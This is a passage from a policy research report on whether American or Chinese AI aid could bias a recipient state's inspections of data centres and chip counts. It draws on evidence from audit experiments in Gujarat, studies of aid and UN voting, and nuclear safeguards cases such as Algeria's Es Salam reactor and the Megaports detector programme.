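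| No violation, expected reward of 4 | 0 | 1 | Clears the site |
| No violation, expected reward of 4, rival replaces half the aid | 0 | −0.5 | Accuses falsely |
| The same, with d = 0.2 | 0 | 1.5 | Clears the site |

A second provider's willingness to replace lost aid therefore discourages suppression, but it also weakens the deterrent to false accusations. A higher chance of exposure discourages both suppression and false accusations.

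The model also suggests that a state with only one provider needs the smallest reward to falsely accuse the other power's firms. A state that gets nothing from the United States has no American aid to lose, so it gains by inventing a violation at an American-supplied site whenever it expects a reward above 2 from China. The United States would have to offer more than 5 to get a state with the starting level of Chinese aid to falsely accuse a Chinese-supplied site.

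The model treats the government as one person who weighs the consequences. In practice, the finance ministry might lose the aid, while the head of the authority would lose his job if a suppressed finding came out, so he might want to report what his minister wants to hide. The model also leaves out officials who would report the missing chips out of honesty. The least certain number is w, because providers have cut off services for other reasons but not, so far, over an AI inspection.

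### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an annual environmental audit. Under the original system each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator to test how this arrangement affected the audits.

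Under the old system, the regulator certified the auditors and could decertify any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator's reviews were mostly a formality. Auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $220, although a thorough audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or stopped auditing to concentrate on consulting.

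The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system, under which:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees;
- staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the readings, without warning and at the same sampling points.

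These repeat visits were back-checks, second inspections of a sample by someone independent of the first inspector. In the second year, an auditor's fee also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, an audit was 29 percentage points more likely than a back-check of the same pollutant to show that a plant met the legal limit. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, or about four-fifths. In the version published in 2013, Duflo and colleagues add that auditors under the old system typically reported emissions just below the limit when the true figure was above it. Incompetent auditors would presumably have erred in both directions, so this looks like deliberate falsification.

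In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement also appears when the researchers compare the same firm's reports under the two systems, a result that differences in skill or character between firms cannot explain. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution, and reported it more accurately when their income no longer depended on the plant and somebody might check.

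The plants then polluted less. J-PAL, a research network to which the economists belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that emissions fell by 28 per cent, and attributes the fall to the plants that had polluted most. The regulator saw only the auditors' overall scores from the back-checks, so no plant risked a fine because of them. Plants seem to have responded to the prospect of an honest audit. An honest national authority might likewise change how operators behave, as well as how much the outside world knows about them.

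The auditors falsified readings most for the pollutants that were most likely to bring a penalty. This remained true under the new system, though they falsified less overall. An authority's record on small matters may therefore be a poor guide to its conduct on large ones. For example, it could fairly report every late form from an American operator and still hide the 48 chips.

Duflo and colleagues explain their results with a model of the same form as the one above. An auditor weighs the extra business he gains from a reputation for leniency against the business he would lose if the regulator struck him off, multiplied by the chance of exposure. When exposure is very unlikely, he will sell a false report for less than an honest one, because the false report also advertises his leniency to other plants. The low prices in Gujarat fit this account, although an auditor who skips the work can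 also afford to charge less.

The Gujarat experiment cannot show how well back-checks work alone. Random assignment and central payment made the auditors less dependent on the plants (a smaller wA), and back-checks made exposure more likely (a larger d). But every plant in the new system got all of these changes together, along with a fee at the high end of the market. The researchers could separate out only the accuracy bonus, because it came a year later. It seems to have improved the reports further, but they had no randomised comparison for it. A state that kept its American or Chinese aid and only added back-checks would be adopting a part of the treatment that was not tested on its own.

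### Later work in India

Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with plants, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose the pairings. Industry pays a fixed fee. The expansion is good evidence that the regulator believed the results, but it is not a replication, because J-PAL gives no new comparison between audits and back-checks. No published trial appears to have repeated the whole package in another country or industry.

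India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules for environmental audits. They too require random assignment, but they leave the fees to later guidelines, and one clause still provides for audits assigned by the project owner. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary on the Indian legal blog Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. If a private auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. The ministry evidently trusts its own inspectors more than private ones, but a foreign government might not.

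*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), also by the Gujarat team, studies government inspectors. The team worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double inspections at some plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it sent inspectors up to ten times a year to those it expected to be dirtiest, and less than once a year to half of all plants. Duflo and colleagues estimate from simulations that the visits it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have, even though its information about the plants was poor.

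A small AI authority with, say, four employees and one car would waste much of its time if it picked sites at random. But officials who are free to choose suspicious sites can also avoid friendly ones. The study cannot show how often officials abuse this discretion, because it measured the effect of inspections on the plants, not whether the inspectors' reports were true.

More recent work in Gujarat relies partly on instruments that send emission readings straight from the chimney. J-PAL reports that plants in Surat cut emissions by 20 to 30 per cent after joining a market in pollution permits. The comparison plants had the same instruments, so this is evidence about the effect of the market and little evidence about replacing inspectors with machines. For a data centre, an automatic count would give a timid official fewer chances to look away, but it would bring back the problem of who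 supplied the counter.

### Who pays the factory auditor

Multinational companies hire auditors to check whether their suppliers' factories respect rules on child labour, wages, working hours and safety. In 2012 auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire killed hundreds of its workers, some of them trapped behind locked emergency exits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examines what influences such audits, using data from 16,795 of them at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. The study is observational, since neither the payers nor the inspectors were assigned at random.

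The average audit found 6.5 violations, but about 8 per cent fewer, or 5.9, when the factory or an agent paid for it instead of the buyer. The estimate compares audits of the same factory, so the difference cannot simply reflect better factories being more willing to pay. But a factory may have improved around the time the payer changed. No one returned to check the findings, so the study cannot show that 6.5 was closer to the truth than 5.9. The analysis was also designed to isolate other influences and included payment only as a control variable.

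An 8 per cent difference is small compared with the Gujarat result, although the two studies measure different things. It may be small because the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory could be paying for an auditor it could not replace. If that explanation is right, a provider that only funds an authority should do less harm than one that also helps to choose its staff. The State Department's right to review letters accepting or rejecting trainees would then deserve more attention than the size of its grants.

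In the same study, audit teams found 4 per cent fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before, perhaps because that person looked in the same places again or had become friendly with the managers. Each extra training course in skills such as spotting manipulated payrolls was associated with 0.14 more violations found per audit, or about one more for every seven courses. Another paper by Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that factories improved more when their auditors were highly trained, especially if the monitoring programme took a cooperative approach.

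Some auditors had also taken courses from the buyers, and Short and colleagues detected no effect of this training on the number of violations. This is the closest evidence here to a test of training by an interested party, and it is mildly reassuring. However, a buyer who pays for an audit usually wants to hear about violations, or at least says so, while a provider state may prefer not to hear about violations by its own firms.

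### From a hired auditor to a state office

In Gujarat, the plant paid its auditor for each report and could hire a different one afterwards. The staff of a national authority are paid by their own treasury. Their aid comes from a foreign government, which has a stake in its firms but does not run the data centre. That government may not care about one operator's missing chips, and where export controls apply it may want them found. A state is therefore less likely to lose its aid over an adverse finding than a Gujarati auditor was to lose a client.

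However, a state with a single provider could lose far more than an audit team in Gujarat, because one finding could cost it its chip supply, maintenance and training. An audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year, so losing one client would not necessarily have ruined it.

An international inspectorate also cannot punish a country's only national authority by striking it off and giving the work to another, as a regulator can with a dishonest auditor. It could distrust the authority's declarations or send more of its own inspectors, but P might be quite small unless the agreement provided for further penalties.

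Writers on AI auditing have already drawn on research of this kind, mostly for private auditors of AI companies. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours letting a regulator choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that pay should not depend on the result, and recommends a cooling-off period for people who move between auditing organisations and the companies they audit. Nobody has yet tested these proposals with a Gujarat-style experiment on AI auditors. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) points out that a conflict of interest can survive even when a public body appoints the auditor, for example if the audited company buys other services from the same auditor. In a recipient state, the customer is instead the government doing the inspecting, and it wants the service to continue. Paying the inspectors from a neutral fund would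 not change that, because the whole government depends on the service, not just the inspectors.

Plants in the old Gujarat market shopped around for lenient auditors, and Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which auditors became laxer as competition increased. A similar problem may arise with data centres, because cloud companies can shop around among host states. A government known for asking difficult questions about serial numbers may lose the next data centre to a neighbour, even if neither Washington nor Beijing withdraws any aid. A second provider would be little help, since its companies can also choose another host.

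## Statistical studies and surveys of donor influence

Governments that receive aid also vote at the United Nations, usually in public, and researchers have been comparing votes with aid for more than sixty years. These studies examine whole governments, which are closer in kind to a national authority than Gujarat's private auditors were. But a vote is a choice between policies, so a second team cannot check it for accuracy.

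### Telling payment from friendship

If recipients of American aid vote with the United States more often than other states do, the aid may have changed their votes, or Washington may give more to governments that already agree with it. A military alliance could also explain both the aid and the votes. *Yet another look at vote buying in the UN General* (2020) cites a 1964 study by Hayward Alker, who compared votes with American and Soviet aid. He found that American aid affected votes on some questions, including whether to admit Communist China.

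Inspections would raise the same difficulty. If Laos inspected a Chinese-supplied data centre too leniently, the cause might be Chinese aid or an old friendship between the two governments. The finding would be wrong either way, but replacing the Chinese aid would help only if the aid were the cause.

Researchers can use Security Council membership to separate the two explanations. Ten of the Council's 15 seats go to states that serve for two years and cannot be re-elected immediately. A government's opinions probably change little on the day it joins or leaves, but its vote becomes more or less valuable to the great powers. States campaign for seats years ahead, so joining is not random, but whether a war breaks out during their term is largely luck.

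Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, studied American economic and military aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. They had 5,425 observations, each for one country in one year, and compared each country with itself at other times. A seat on the Council brought 59 per cent more American aid. Average aid was about $26 million a year at 1996 prices, so the increase would be worth roughly $16 million to a typical recipient. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from about zero to 155 per cent.

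The timing makes a stronger case than the average. These are the estimates for the years around a term, with the published coefficients converted into percentages:

| Year | American aid compared with the country's other years |
|---|---|
| Year before election | −4% |
| Year of election | +52% |
| First year on the Council | +55% |
| Second year on the Council | +104% |
| First year after the term | +22% |
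| Second year after the term | +16% |

The estimated rise in aid is clearly different from zero on its own only in the second year on the Council. But the rise over the election year and the term combined is significantly larger than in the surrounding years. If donors had given more just because a poor country's new prominence made them notice its needs, the extra aid should have lasted longer.

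Kuziemko and Werker also sorted the years by how many New York Times articles mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. Council members received almost no extra American aid in the third of years with the fewest articles, and nearly 170 per cent more in the third with the most. UN development aid to members rose by 8 per cent on average, which could be due to chance, but by 53 per cent in the years with the most articles. The increase seems to have come through UNICEF, the UN children's agency, over which the United States has long had great influence.

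Kuziemko and Werker measured the aid that Security Council members received, not how they voted. Their results are good evidence that the United States gives more aid when a vote is worth more, but weaker evidence that the aid changed anyone's vote, since some of it may have gone to governments that would have voted the same way without it.

The United States was willing to pay for the votes of rotating members of the UN Security Council, even though each has very little power. The political scientist Barry O'Neill calculated from the voting rules that a rotating member holds less than 0.2 per cent of the Council's voting power, against 19.6 per cent for a permanent member. A national authority may be the only body that has counted the chips in a data centre before international inspectors arrive, so its finding could be worth more to a provider of AI assistance than a rotating member's vote.

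Aid can also fall. Yemen lost American aid after it refused to support the use of force against Iraq in the Gulf War. A state that saw this would have had some reason to believe that displeasing a provider could lead to a loss of aid.

### American aid and recorded votes

*Buying Votes and International Organizations* uses Security Council records from 1960 to 2015 to add the votes that Kuziemko and Werker left out. American allies received more bilateral aid when they voted with the United States. Less friendly states received loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) instead. The paper attributes this difference to the American government's wish to hide unpopular favours from voters at home.

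An investigator who examines only the provider's own aid budget could miss a reward for a lenient inspection. The reward might instead come through the American fund for AI adoption at the World Bank or a project that WAICO arranged, though neither has a record yet.

In *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006) used data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002 and separated aid by type. They found strong evidence that American aid bought agreement with American positions. Most of the effect came from untied grants and general budget support, money that a treasury can spend as it likes. They found no comparable pattern for aid from the other G7 members.

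On this evidence, training courses and volunteers should give a provider less influence than budget support, because a finance minister values a course less than the same sum in cash. The findings are harder to apply to data centres, because these studies measure how much aid arrives in a year. A state that has moved its ministries onto one supplier's servers still depends on them in years when it receives no aid.

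States do not always give in to donor pressure. In December 2017 President Trump threatened to cut aid to countries that supported a General Assembly resolution against American recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital. The resolution passed by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions, and large recipients of American aid such as Afghanistan, Egypt, Iraq and Jordan voted for it. But Jerusalem is an unusually emotional subject in those countries, and 48 missing chips would not cause mass protests. Governments might be more willing to give in to a donor over a finding that nobody at home cares about.

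*Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) finds that states which give more aid are more likely to win a seat on the Council. The General Assembly fills those seats by secret ballot, so a donor cannot check who kept a promise. Aid may therefore help a donor win votes it cannot see, although large donors may also run better campaigns or be more popular for other reasons. Still, keeping inspection files confidential may not remove a provider's influence over what goes into them.

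The closure of the US Agency for International Development in 2025 should allow a better test of donor influence. That March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration had cancelled 83 per cent of the agency's programmes. The cuts hit friendly and unfriendly governments alike, so researchers could compare states that had relied heavily on the agency with states that had not. No published study appears to have made this comparison for UN votes yet.

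Such a study would have to account for changes in American policy. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a European-backed resolution on Ukraine. This lowered its measured agreement with every government that voted for the resolution, even those whose views had not changed. Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten have developed a method that reduces this problem by using resolutions that recur each year to place all states on a common scale.

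There also seems to be no comparable study of digital aid alone or of votes on technical standards. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets many telecommunications standards, approves most of them by consensus, which leaves little voting data to analyse.

### Chinese finance and Chinese positions

Research on Chinese aid has to distinguish it from commercial lending. In *Apples and Dragon Fruits*, Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) studied the finance that China promised to African countries between 2000 and 2013, separating official development assistance (grants and cheap loans intended for development) from loans on commercial terms. Foreign policy mainly explained where the development assistance went, while economic interests better explained where the commercial loans went.

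In 2016 The Economist used figures from AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary, to estimate how Chinese aid to African states follows their votes. It found that a state that voted with China an extra 10 per cent of the time would receive on average 86 per cent more official aid. This is a correlation across governments and doesn't show that China was buying votes, since it may have been supporting its friends.

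AidData's *Rogue agent or team player* describes the link between Chinese aid and UN General Assembly votes as strikingly similar to the behaviour of Western donors. It attributes China's reputation as a rogue donor to its commercial finance, which goes disproportionately to corrupt and resource-rich countries. A Chinese loan for a data centre could count as either aid or commercial finance, depending on its terms.

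In *Hidden Strings Attached?*, Räss, Ren and Wagner (2022) asked instead whether votes follow the commercially oriented finance. They found that recipients moved towards Chinese positions in the General Assembly, with a strong effect among democracies and none among autocracies.

This is better evidence of influence than the same pattern would be for political aid. If China chooses where to lend for business reasons, it is less likely to be rewarding governments for votes they have already cast. Something else could still explain both the loans and the votes, such as a new government that wants both a railway and closer relations with China. The result for autocracies is harder to interpret because many of them already voted with China most of the time and may have had little room to move closer.

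The evidence on trade is less clear. Carmody, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2019) compared African states' votes and speeches at the United Nations with how much they traded with China. On one measure, more trade with China was associated with positions closer to those of the United States, although some commentators argue that China's growing economic ties with Africa have increased its political influence there. A researcher who used only one measure might have reached the opposite conclusion.

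In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted on whether to debate an assessment by the UN human rights office of conditions in Xinjiang, in western China. The vote was unusually relevant to verification because the assessment contained findings of fact about a major provider of AI assistance. The 47-member council rejected the debate by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. Senegal, which has a Huawei-equipped national data centre, voted against. Malaysia abstained, and Somalia was the only African state to vote in favour.

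Chinese finance may have influenced some of these governments, but several of the 19 oppose on principle singling out any country, and some have their own human rights records to protect. The vote shows that governments can keep an unwelcome finding off an agenda without disputing it. A national authority could similarly avoid an unwelcome finding if it were free to leave a site unexamined.

Most of this research considers one donor at a time. In *Shifting political influence?*, Steinwand treats the recipient as an agent with several principals, China and the Western donors, each wanting something different from the same vote. This approach suits Malaysia or Vietnam better than studying Chinese or American aid alone, because the value of one provider's offer depends on what the other is offering.

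### Nuclear assistance and weapons programmes

The statistical work closest to arms control examines whether peaceful nuclear help leads to the spread of nuclear weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) uses data on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between pairs of states from 1950 to 2000. States that received such help, even in the form of training for scientists, were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a weapon, especially if they also faced security threats.

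The journal published a set of objections to the finding, with Fuhrmann's reply, in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). In separate work, Matthew Kroenig traced proliferation to a narrower kind of help, such as weapon designs and plants for making bomb fuel. Causation is again hard to establish, because a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to sign agreements for peaceful reactors. A signed agreement may also lead to a working reactor or to nothing, like the cloud contracts in the count of Huawei's deals.

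*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) Technical Cooperation programme, which gives member states equipment, advice and training for peaceful uses of nuclear technology. It found that between 1972 and 2005, assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from uranium ore to spent fuel, was a significant factor in whether states pursued nuclear weapons. So assistance carried a proliferation risk even when it came from an international organisation that also sends inspectors.

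Other scholars think the overall danger is small. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that policies adopted out of fear of proliferation have largely prevented it. An energy programme makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect because it attracts outside attention, and it gives the state more to lose from sanctions. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civil nuclear cooperation may often hold back a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

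Fuhrmann's result, applied to AI, suggests that technicians who learn to run a declared cluster could also run a hidden one. The counter-argument is that a state that depends on foreign chips has good reason not to try, though both may be true of the same state.

Neither Fuhrmann nor Brown and Kaplow measured biased inspection, and their data contain no inspection findings. They measured whether a government pursued or obtained a nuclear weapon. A government might do that while its own nuclear accountants sent accurate reports on every civilian site. A state could also obey the law and still scrutinize a Russian reactor more closely than a French one.

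### When a technical office has something to lose

Economic forecasts provide better evidence on technical judgements because they can later be compared with actual outcomes. Axel Dreher, Silvia Marchesi and James Vreeland (2008) examined IMF forecasts for 157 countries between 1999 and 2005. Countries that voted with the United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, in the UN General Assembly received lower inflation forecasts, which make a government look better. Inflation forecasts were also biased downwards for countries that owed the IMF more relative to their GDP, perhaps because bad news about a borrower would reflect badly on the lender.

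The IMF's economists are well trained and well paid, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for the errors in their forecasts. In that respect the study resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, with actual inflation in place of the second reading, but the staff worked for an international organisation rather than a recipient's ministry. The study also cannot show whether anyone instructed the economists or whether they just learned which forecasts caused trouble with their superiors.

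A case at the World Bank gives some idea of how donor influence works. The bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, hired by the bank to investigate, reported that staff had changed data on China for the 2018 edition under pressure from the bank's leadership. The changes moved China from 85th place to 78th. When they were made, the bank was negotiating a capital increase and wanted China's support. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive during that period, denied pressuring staff.

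Seven places in a ranking is a small favour, and the bank itself later exposed it. But the bank took almost three years to announce that it had found irregularities, and it had far more money and auditors than the office with four employees and one car. The case also suggests that a provider can exert influence through managers who want something from it, even when the people doing the measurements have no contact with the provider.

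### What officials and elites tell interviewers

AidData's *Listening to Leaders* surveys ask people in recipient countries about donors. They go mainly to government officials, but also to people in civil society, business and donor organisations. In 2020, 6,807 people in 141 countries and territories replied, a small fraction of those invited. Respondents named the donors they had worked with and rated how influential each was in shaping policy priorities, on a four-point scale from not at all to very influential. They also rated how helpful each donor was in carrying out reforms.

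International organisations took most of the top places for influence. The United States ranked ahead of China, though China had climbed into the top ten. Only people who had worked with a donor rated it, and they may overstate its importance.

Officials could rate a donor "influential" because its advice was good or because the minister was afraid of it. An official who had adopted a sensible American rule on server safety and one who had dropped a case after a call from the American embassy could give the same rating. Even a very high rating would therefore be weak evidence of whether the government treated American and Chinese firms alike.

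The annual ISEAS survey covers about 2,000 people in South-East Asia, including researchers, business people, officials, journalists and staff of civil-society groups. It recruits people who follow regional affairs instead of drawing a random sample, and it gives each country equal weight. In its best-known question, respondents choose whether ASEAN, the region's association of states, should align with China or the United States if forced to pick one. The share choosing China was 38.9 per cent in 2023, 50.5 per cent in 2024 and 47.7 per cent in 2025.

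Some national results have changed even faster. In Singapore, the share choosing China rose from 38.5 per cent in 2024 to 66.3 per cent in 2026. In Malaysia, it rose from 54.8 per cent in 2023 to 75.1 per cent in 2024, which many analysts linked to anger over American support for Israel in Gaza. Data centres and training places did not change by a comparable amount in those years, so the survey question mostly measures something other than the effect of AI assistance.

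ISEAS also asks how confident respondents are that each power will "do the right thing" for global peace, security, prosperity and governance. In 2025, 47.2 per cent expressed confidence in the United States and 36.6 per cent in China. An inspector might well share these opinions and still count correctly, but they may matter more when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, an inspector who trusts the United States could more readily believe an American operator who says that 48 chips went back to the manufacturer.

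A survey experiment could test whether a supplier's nationality affects how officials judge an inspection. Researchers would give officials the same inspection file, varying only the supplier's nationality at random, and ask whether they would accept the explanation in it or demand shipping papers. Each official would see only one version, which would make it harder to hide a preference. No such experiment on AI inspections appears to exist.

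### Whether the two providers differ

American and Chinese aid are both measurably linked to UN votes, but the published estimates do not allow a fair comparison of how strong the two links are. The main American result for the General Assembly covers 1973 to 2002 and depends on grants and budget support. The Chinese result on influence covers a later period and commercial finance. If one study reports a larger coefficient, the difference could come from the years, the type of money or the choice of votes.

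Most developing states vote with China much more often than with the United States, on subjects such as Palestine, sanctions and the rights of developing countries. The United States therefore has more votes to gain. If a country already agrees with China on almost everything, its voting record cannot show much Chinese influence, even if that influence is strong.

Inspection would start from a different position than UN voting, because a national authority has no long record of siding with developing countries against the West over how many chips a building holds. A second count could also expose a false finding, a risk that UN delegates don't face. That should make findings harder to buy than votes. But a clerk can accept a doubtful form without anyone noticing, whereas delegates vote in public on matters that newspapers cover.

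The form of assistance may matter more than which country provides it. American packages are commercial exports, often with loans from federal lenders, and Chinese data centres usually come with loans too. Both now look more like the finance that Räss and colleagues studied than the grants to which Dreher and colleagues traced American influence. If commercial dependence on Chinese lenders changes how states vote, there is no obvious reason why dependence on the Export-Import Bank in Washington would not.

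## Arms control cases in which the supplier's identity mattered

The statistical work on nuclear assistance shows which recipients later sought a bomb, but not how anyone inspected them, so this section describes four individual cases. In each, a state supplied nuclear technology or detection equipment and also had a stake in what inspectors would find.

### How American inspection rights passed to the IAEA

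In the 1950s the United States began supplying friendly countries with research reactors and fuel, on condition that they used them peacefully. The IAEA opened in 1957 but did not approve its first safeguards procedures until 1961. (Safeguards are the records, reports and inspections that show whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use.) In the meantime the United States, as the supplier, did the checking itself. Under a typical agreement, its officials could review a reactor's design, demand its operating records and visit it to account for the fuel. The appendices to *International Agreements for Cooperation*, a 1965 U.S. congressional hearing, include material on these inspections.

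An American inspector at a Japanese reactor had reason to be strict, because his government did not want its fuel to end up in a bomb, and reason to be lenient, because it wanted to sell more reactors and keep an ally. He might also learn things about the Japanese nuclear industry that American companies would have wanted to know.

During the 1960s, after the Soviet Union had dropped its opposition to IAEA safeguards, the United States handed these inspections over to the agency. "The World and Japan" Database's *Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan* (1963) sets out how this worked in one country:

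- Japan and the United States jointly told the IAEA about each shipment, normally within two weeks of its arrival.
- The agency added the shipment to an inventory and sent the inventory to both governments every three months.
- Japan reported the plutonium that the listed equipment and fuel produced, and the agency could check the calculation.
- The agency's inspectors could make routine and special visits, at the agency's expense.
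- The United States suspended its own rights over an item for as long as the item was in the inventory.

The IAEA could not share what it learned with any government without the consent of the state concerned. The United States therefore lost its automatic access to the results as well as its right to visit, although the agency would have had to notify it of a violation. The United States also accepted some inspection itself. If Japan sent plutonium back, the United States had to keep it out of military use and let IAEA inspectors visit that material, or an equivalent amount, on American soil.

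If the IAEA replied within 30 days that it could not safeguard a shipment, the item stayed off the inventory and the American rights still applied to it. Any party could end the agreement with six months' notice. But the arrangement lasted, and IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* (1963) lists a 1968 protocol that extended it.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the IAEA's inspectors found more in Japan than the Americans had, because the results are confidential. The agreement is good evidence that a supplier will sometimes give up its inspection rights, but it does not show that the findings became fairer.

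American law now requires more than it did in 1963. According to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer for Congress, a recipient without nuclear weapons has had to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities since 1978, whoever supplied them. The later agreement with Japan contains this condition (copy held by NTI, an American non-profit organisation). A country that buys an American reactor and then a Russian one must open both to the same inspectors, so the supplier's condition makes inspection more even. Malaysia's planned register of chips would have the opposite effect, because it would cover only chips under American export controls.

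The United States keeps some control over nuclear goods after it supplies them. Recipients need American approval to reprocess the fuel or transfer it to a third country. The United States can also demand its goods back if a recipient tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement.

The United States has relaxed its rules when it wanted to. Kerr and Nikitin note that in 2006 Congress exempted cooperation with India from some of the usual requirements. India had tested nuclear explosives and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, but Washington wanted closer relations with India and American companies hoped for contracts. The exemption let India keep some sites closed to inspectors, but there is no sign that it affected inspectors' reports on the others.

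### The Chinese reactor at Es Salam

In 1983 China contracted to build the Es Salam research reactor in Algeria, about 250 kilometres south of Algiers. The deal did not include IAEA safeguards, and China later explained that it was not yet a member of the agency at the time. Algeria's first research reactor, which Argentina supplied, had safeguards and caused no controversy, according to *1991 Controversy over Algerian Nuclear Reactor Led Washington to Seek Chinese Assistance* (Burr, 2007), a collection of declassified American documents.

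For years, no international inspector visited the Chinese project in Algeria. The State Department received papers about it in 1988, but its intelligence bureau mislaid them and found them only in March 1991, during a search of its files. By then American satellites had photographed the site. On 11 April 1991 The Washington Times reported that China was helping Algeria to develop nuclear weapons.

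The evidence about the reactor's purpose was ambiguous. Algeria and China described a 15-megawatt reactor, but the cooling towers looked big enough for one of up to 50 megawatts, which could have made plutonium for at least one bomb a year. An anti-aircraft missile battery had been near the site, but it was there for about as long as the Gulf War lasted, and Algeria had removed it in March. The Los Angeles Times' *China May Be Giving A-Arms Aid to Algeria* reported that military intelligence analysts believed the reactor was for weapons, while their colleagues at the State Department were not convinced. Press reports also disagreed about where the reactor was, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Algeria Special Weapons* lists two wrong locations.

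China had more at stake than one sale, because it was preparing to join the NPT and the United States was about to decide whether to renew China's normal trade terms. Robert Kimmitt, an American under secretary of state, told China's vice foreign minister that Washington would make that decision "against the backdrop of China's actions". By the end of May, China had publicly denied that the reactor had any military purpose and had given American diplomats a paper on the reactor and the nuclear material it had supplied. According to the American official who received the paper, China was also encouraging Algeria to accept safeguards quickly.

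China had sold Algeria the reactor without inspections but was now helping to bring inspectors in. It might have done so without American pressure, since it wanted to join the NPT with a good record. Still, the United States evidently thought it worth working through China, and it kept its pressure on Algeria quiet because the country was about to hold elections. If a host refused to open a Chinese-supplied data centre to inspectors, the United States might similarly get further by pressing China than by pressing the host.

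IAEA inspections began in 1992, and Algeria joined the NPT in 1995. No public evidence of a weapons programme has emerged, but suspicion persisted. A Spanish intelligence report, quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *El Cesid Warns That Algeria Can Have the Capacity to Produce Military*, maintained after inspections had begun that Algeria had made its agreements with China and Argentina to produce plutonium for weapons. If Algeria's account was true, it remained under suspicion despite an accurate declaration. The doubts may still have been reasonable, because the IAEA could not inspect every facility and Algeria had apparently told it little about the project's origins.

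Algeria kept its Chinese supplier after accepting inspectors. The company that built the site signed contracts in 2014 to upgrade the reactor, which has since restarted, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Algerian research reactor restarts after upgrades*. This is mildly reassuring for a host that fears losing Chinese maintenance if it lets inspectors in. It also shows how long a recipient can depend on its original supplier, since Algeria went back to the same company three decades after the first contract.

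### American detectors in foreign ports

In 2003 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, began giving foreign seaports radiation detectors to scan shipping containers. Under this program, the Megaports Initiative, the NNSA also trained local customs officers and maintained the equipment for about three years before the host took over. The United States wanted thorough inspections because, as the NNSA describes it, the work stops material that "might eventually reach the United States", but it depended on the host's officers to carry them out.

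The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the initiative several times. GAO's *Preventing Nuclear Smuggling* (2005) found that the Americans had finished work at only two ports and had been unable to reach agreement with China. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Smuggling* (2012) found that by August 2012 they had finished 42 of a planned 100 ports and had spent about $850 million. Of the 42, four were in Panama, two in Malaysia and one in Kenya.

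The equipment also sent information back to the United States. Every month, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee analysed scanning data from most of the participating countries, mainly to check that the detectors were working, but it also collected the number of containers scanned and the rate of alarms. The hosts had agreed to this, and GAO reports no misuse, but the maintenance arrangement still gave a foreign government regular information about activity at the ports.

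China eventually accepted detectors at one port, Shanghai, but refused to share the data because it considered the trade information in it proprietary. It also made the NNSA buy Chinese detectors, which the Americans then tested, and agreed to scan only exports. A country with less trade would probably have had more trouble getting these terms. A national authority that accepts a provider's software for counting chips would face the same choice about what data the software sends back to the provider, most likely with less bargaining power than China had.

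Thirteen countries reported about 155 seizures of radioactive material found by the detectors, including contaminated scrap metal in Jamaica and improperly discarded medical isotopes in Spain. But much of the cargo went unchecked. The four Panamanian ports scanned less than 1 per cent of their containers. At one port in another country, about 200 containers a day set off the first alarm, and customs officers rescanned only two or three of them to identify the source. American ports have to rescan every container that sets off an alarm. At a Caribbean port, American officials in the next room heard alarms go unanswered for several hours to a week.

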